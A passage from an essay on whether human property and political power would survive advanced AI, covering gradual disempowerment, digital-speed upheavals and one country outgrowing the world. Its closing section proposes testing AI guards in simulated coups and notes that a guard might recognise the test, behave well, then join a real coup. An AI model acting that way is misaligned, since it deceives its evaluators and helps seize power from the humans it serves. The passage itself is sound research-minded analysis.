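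Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They acknowledge the argument that democracy spread because industry depended on workers who could organise, and that a government with a robot army could suppress a revolt without popular support. But they suggest that, just as people who no longer get exercise at work can go to the gym, a society that no longer needs workers could deliberately find other ways to give ordinary people a say once they lose their bargaining power.

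Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds this unconvincing. In his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he argues that humans control states partly by voting and partly because they do the state's thinking, staff its police and army, and can revolt. He expects states to depend less on humans in all these ways around the time labour loses its share of income. Police could predict dissent before it formed, and AI systems would coordinate better than people. The three rules for copying would then be of little use, since they require a state that humans still control.

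Digital politics could also move quickly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them. For example, if a country has one such upheaval every century and digital society runs a thousand times as fast, an 80-year life would contain about 800. An owner with a 99% chance of keeping their property each time would have a 0.03% chance of keeping it through all of them.

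Bostrom and Shulman therefore want extremely stable institutions, and they think AI could provide them. Exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a constitution could protect either minority rights or a tyrant for a very long time.

Some threats to property might develop without anyone breaking a rule. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether the leading AI country could produce more than 99% of world output through growth alone. If a country began with a quarter of world output and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world took two years to double, it would pass 99% after about 16 years. In Forethought's summary of the piece, Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow the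 others if they neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

Saturation would end this growth but leave the winner's advantage in place. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow to overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than a damaging early attack, and that the winning side could then coerce others with little effort. Trammell and Patel add that a country could grow fastest by attracting the most capital, perhaps through low taxes, and then threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it. Human property in other countries would then depend on that country's restraint.

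### What would show that property will hold

Researchers could study the defender's advantage by giving AI attackers and defenders fixed budgets and having them compete to control real or simulated factories. They would need to measure how much defenders had to spend to offset each dollar of attack, and whether attackers could take over the machines undamaged. In the contest over property, each unit of defence would have to count as 12 units of attack for humans to keep 90% of their contested property while spending only 5% of their income.

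They could also test the AI systems that would enforce the law. Since digital minds can be identical, researchers could place copies of the same guard in thousands of simulated coups, including some in which it would gain by joining. But a guard that recognised the simulation might behave well there and still join a real coup. Bostrom and Shulman also note that attackers could use copies to find a weakness and then exploit it in all the others.

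Researchers could also use historical records to test whether wealthy groups that stopped providing soldiers, workers or officials lost their property more often than groups that still provided them. If both lost it equally often, Kulveit's argument would look weaker. But even several centuries of secure property would be weak evidence about the billions of years for which someone might own a galaxy.

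Court cases between humans and AI owners would be more direct evidence. It would be a good sign if an AI owner lost a case and gave up the property even though it had enough force to keep it. The property would need to be valuable enough to fight over, because a patient owner might accept small losses to keep its reputation.
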